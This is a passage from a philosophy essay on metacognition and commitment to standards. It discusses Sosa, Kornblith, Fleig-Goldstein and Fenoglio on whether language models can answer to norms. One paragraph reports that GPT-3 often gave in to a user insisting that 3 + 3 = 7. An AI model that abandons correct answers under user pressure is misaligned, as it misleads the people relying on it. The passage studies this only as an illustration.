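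Some psychologists reply that the two abilities develop together. Lyons and Ghetti found that children aged three to five skipped questions in a pattern that matched their spoken reports of confidence. Proust answers that the experimenters had first taught the children to put their uncertainty into words, which could have produced the match.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers raises a different objection. He explains the behaviour of animals and young children by a basic form of questioning, which is an attitude towards the world. A child who wonders where a toy is, for example, need not represent her own ignorance. Proust partly agrees, since in her account the child doesn't represent a mental state either. She thinks the disagreement is largely about how to define "metacognition", and she prefers Nelson and Narens's functional definition.

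That reply is convincing for monitoring one's output, which a system can do without describing itself as having beliefs. But procedural metacognition is not automatically separate from acting. The number of alternatives that come to mind resembles the spread of a language model's probability over possible answers, so a feeling based on that number could be a first-order readout. The time an answer took is a better candidate for a separate signal, because it need not have influenced which answer the system chose.

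### Assessing whether one would succeed

Ernest Sosa, a philosopher who treats knowledge as a kind of skilled performance, requires more than a reliable feeling. In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), he distinguishes performances that succeed through skill from those that are also guided by a competent assessment that they would succeed through skill. A hunter may hit a distant target through skill and still have chosen the shot badly, because she had no idea whether it was within her range. The best shots also require skill at judging which shots to take.

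This demands both skill at a task and accurate knowledge of that skill, and either can exist without the other. A poor archer, for example, may know her range exactly.

Hilary Kornblith presses the regress objection in *On Reflection* (2012). Assessing a shot is itself a performance that can go wrong. If a shot needs an assessment to be fully creditable, the assessment seems to need one too, and so on without end. If the assessment can be creditable without a further check, it is unclear why the shot could not be.

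Sosa can accept that the assessment needs no further assessment, as long as it is competent. He can say that the shot does need one because assessment lets the archer pass up shots she would miss, which skill at shooting alone does not. A third level would be worth having only if it further improved her choice of shots, and at some point another level would not. This reply stops the regress but makes the value of each level an empirical question. It also leaves open how the assessment works. A model that compares the probability of its answer with a well-chosen threshold might satisfy Sosa's demand using only the signal that selected the answer.

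### What commits a system to a standard

A system may judge its work by a standard without being committed to it. A person can mark essays by rules she thinks are silly. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test for commitment that does not require finding beliefs or desires inside the system. It relies on the idea of a strategy that is the best available to a system given its limits:

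best strategy = the s in S(C) with the highest performance

Here C is the system's constraints, such as limited memory, time or information, and S(C) is the set of strategies possible under them. Performance is measured against a stated goal in a stated environment. When the experimenter changes the constraints, a system with what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity switches to the best strategy in the new set. For example, a rule for choosing chess moves may be excellent for a program that looks five moves ahead but poor for one that looks fifty ahead. A program that gains the extra depth but keeps the old rule fails the test.

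A system committed to a rule does its best to follow it under pressure and gets better at following it when it can. A disposition to follow the rule is not enough for commitment, because it may disappear as soon as following the rule gets harder, and the system may make no effort to improve it. The fewer constraints defeat a commitment, the stronger it is. If one model gives up correct answers only in very long conversations, and another gives them up both in long conversations and when a user objects, the first is more committed to giving correct answers.

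Fleig-Goldstein thinks some language models have limited commitments of this kind. GPT-3 would often agree with a user who insisted that 3 + 3 = 7, while GPT-4 kept answering 6. By contrast, some image generators respond to a request for a room with no elephant by drawing an elephant, apologise when the user points this out, and then draw another.

The arithmetic example is weaker than it looks because GPT-4 may simply have a stronger disposition to say 6, without changing its strategy when the user objects. Fleig-Goldstein requires a system to compensate for the added difficulty, and a correct answer alone doesn't show that it did. Another problem is that the experimenter chooses the goal. A driver who cares only about fines may adapt skilfully to keep within the speed limit without being committed to the law itself. Fleig-Goldstein's best reply is to test further. If the driver speeds once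 the fines are gone, her commitment has a limit. But no finite set of tests can rule out limits under untested conditions.

### Whether self-modelling can amount to answering to a norm

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that any such test could succeed. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, he holds that making a commitment means taking a position in a social practice where others can challenge what a speaker says and ask for reasons, and the speaker bears the consequences if those reasons fail. In his view, only people hold this position in exchanges with language models. They decide whether an output is correct and take responsibility for using it.

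Fenoglio accepts that models can represent some of their own states and report on them. In his view, this shows a causal connection between the state and the report, but a causal connection, however good, is not a commitment. A perfect self-test, for example, does not make a smoke alarm owe anyone an accurate alarm. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the position they lack, but rules out inferring that a system has it from what the system can do.

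One obvious objection is that no evidence about a system's behaviour could count against this view. Fenoglio says this is by design, since the criterion concerns a system's position in a practice and not its abilities. Fleig-Goldstein's account suggests a better objection, which is that people do not assign such positions arbitrarily. They hold an adult driver responsible and not a small child largely because the adult can recognise a mistake and do better. If abilities make it reasonable to give someone the position, then evidence of those abilities matters to who should have it, even if it does not settle who has it.

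Neither account addresses whether a system can monitor its performance separately from acting. If a model rejects 398, passes 408 and changes its verdict on a summary when the standard changes, it has applied those standards, whether or not anyone can hold it to them. Fenoglio's argument doesn't show that the model lacks this ability, but it does count against calling the model accountable for its verdicts. On his view, the person who relies on a verdict remains responsible for checking it.
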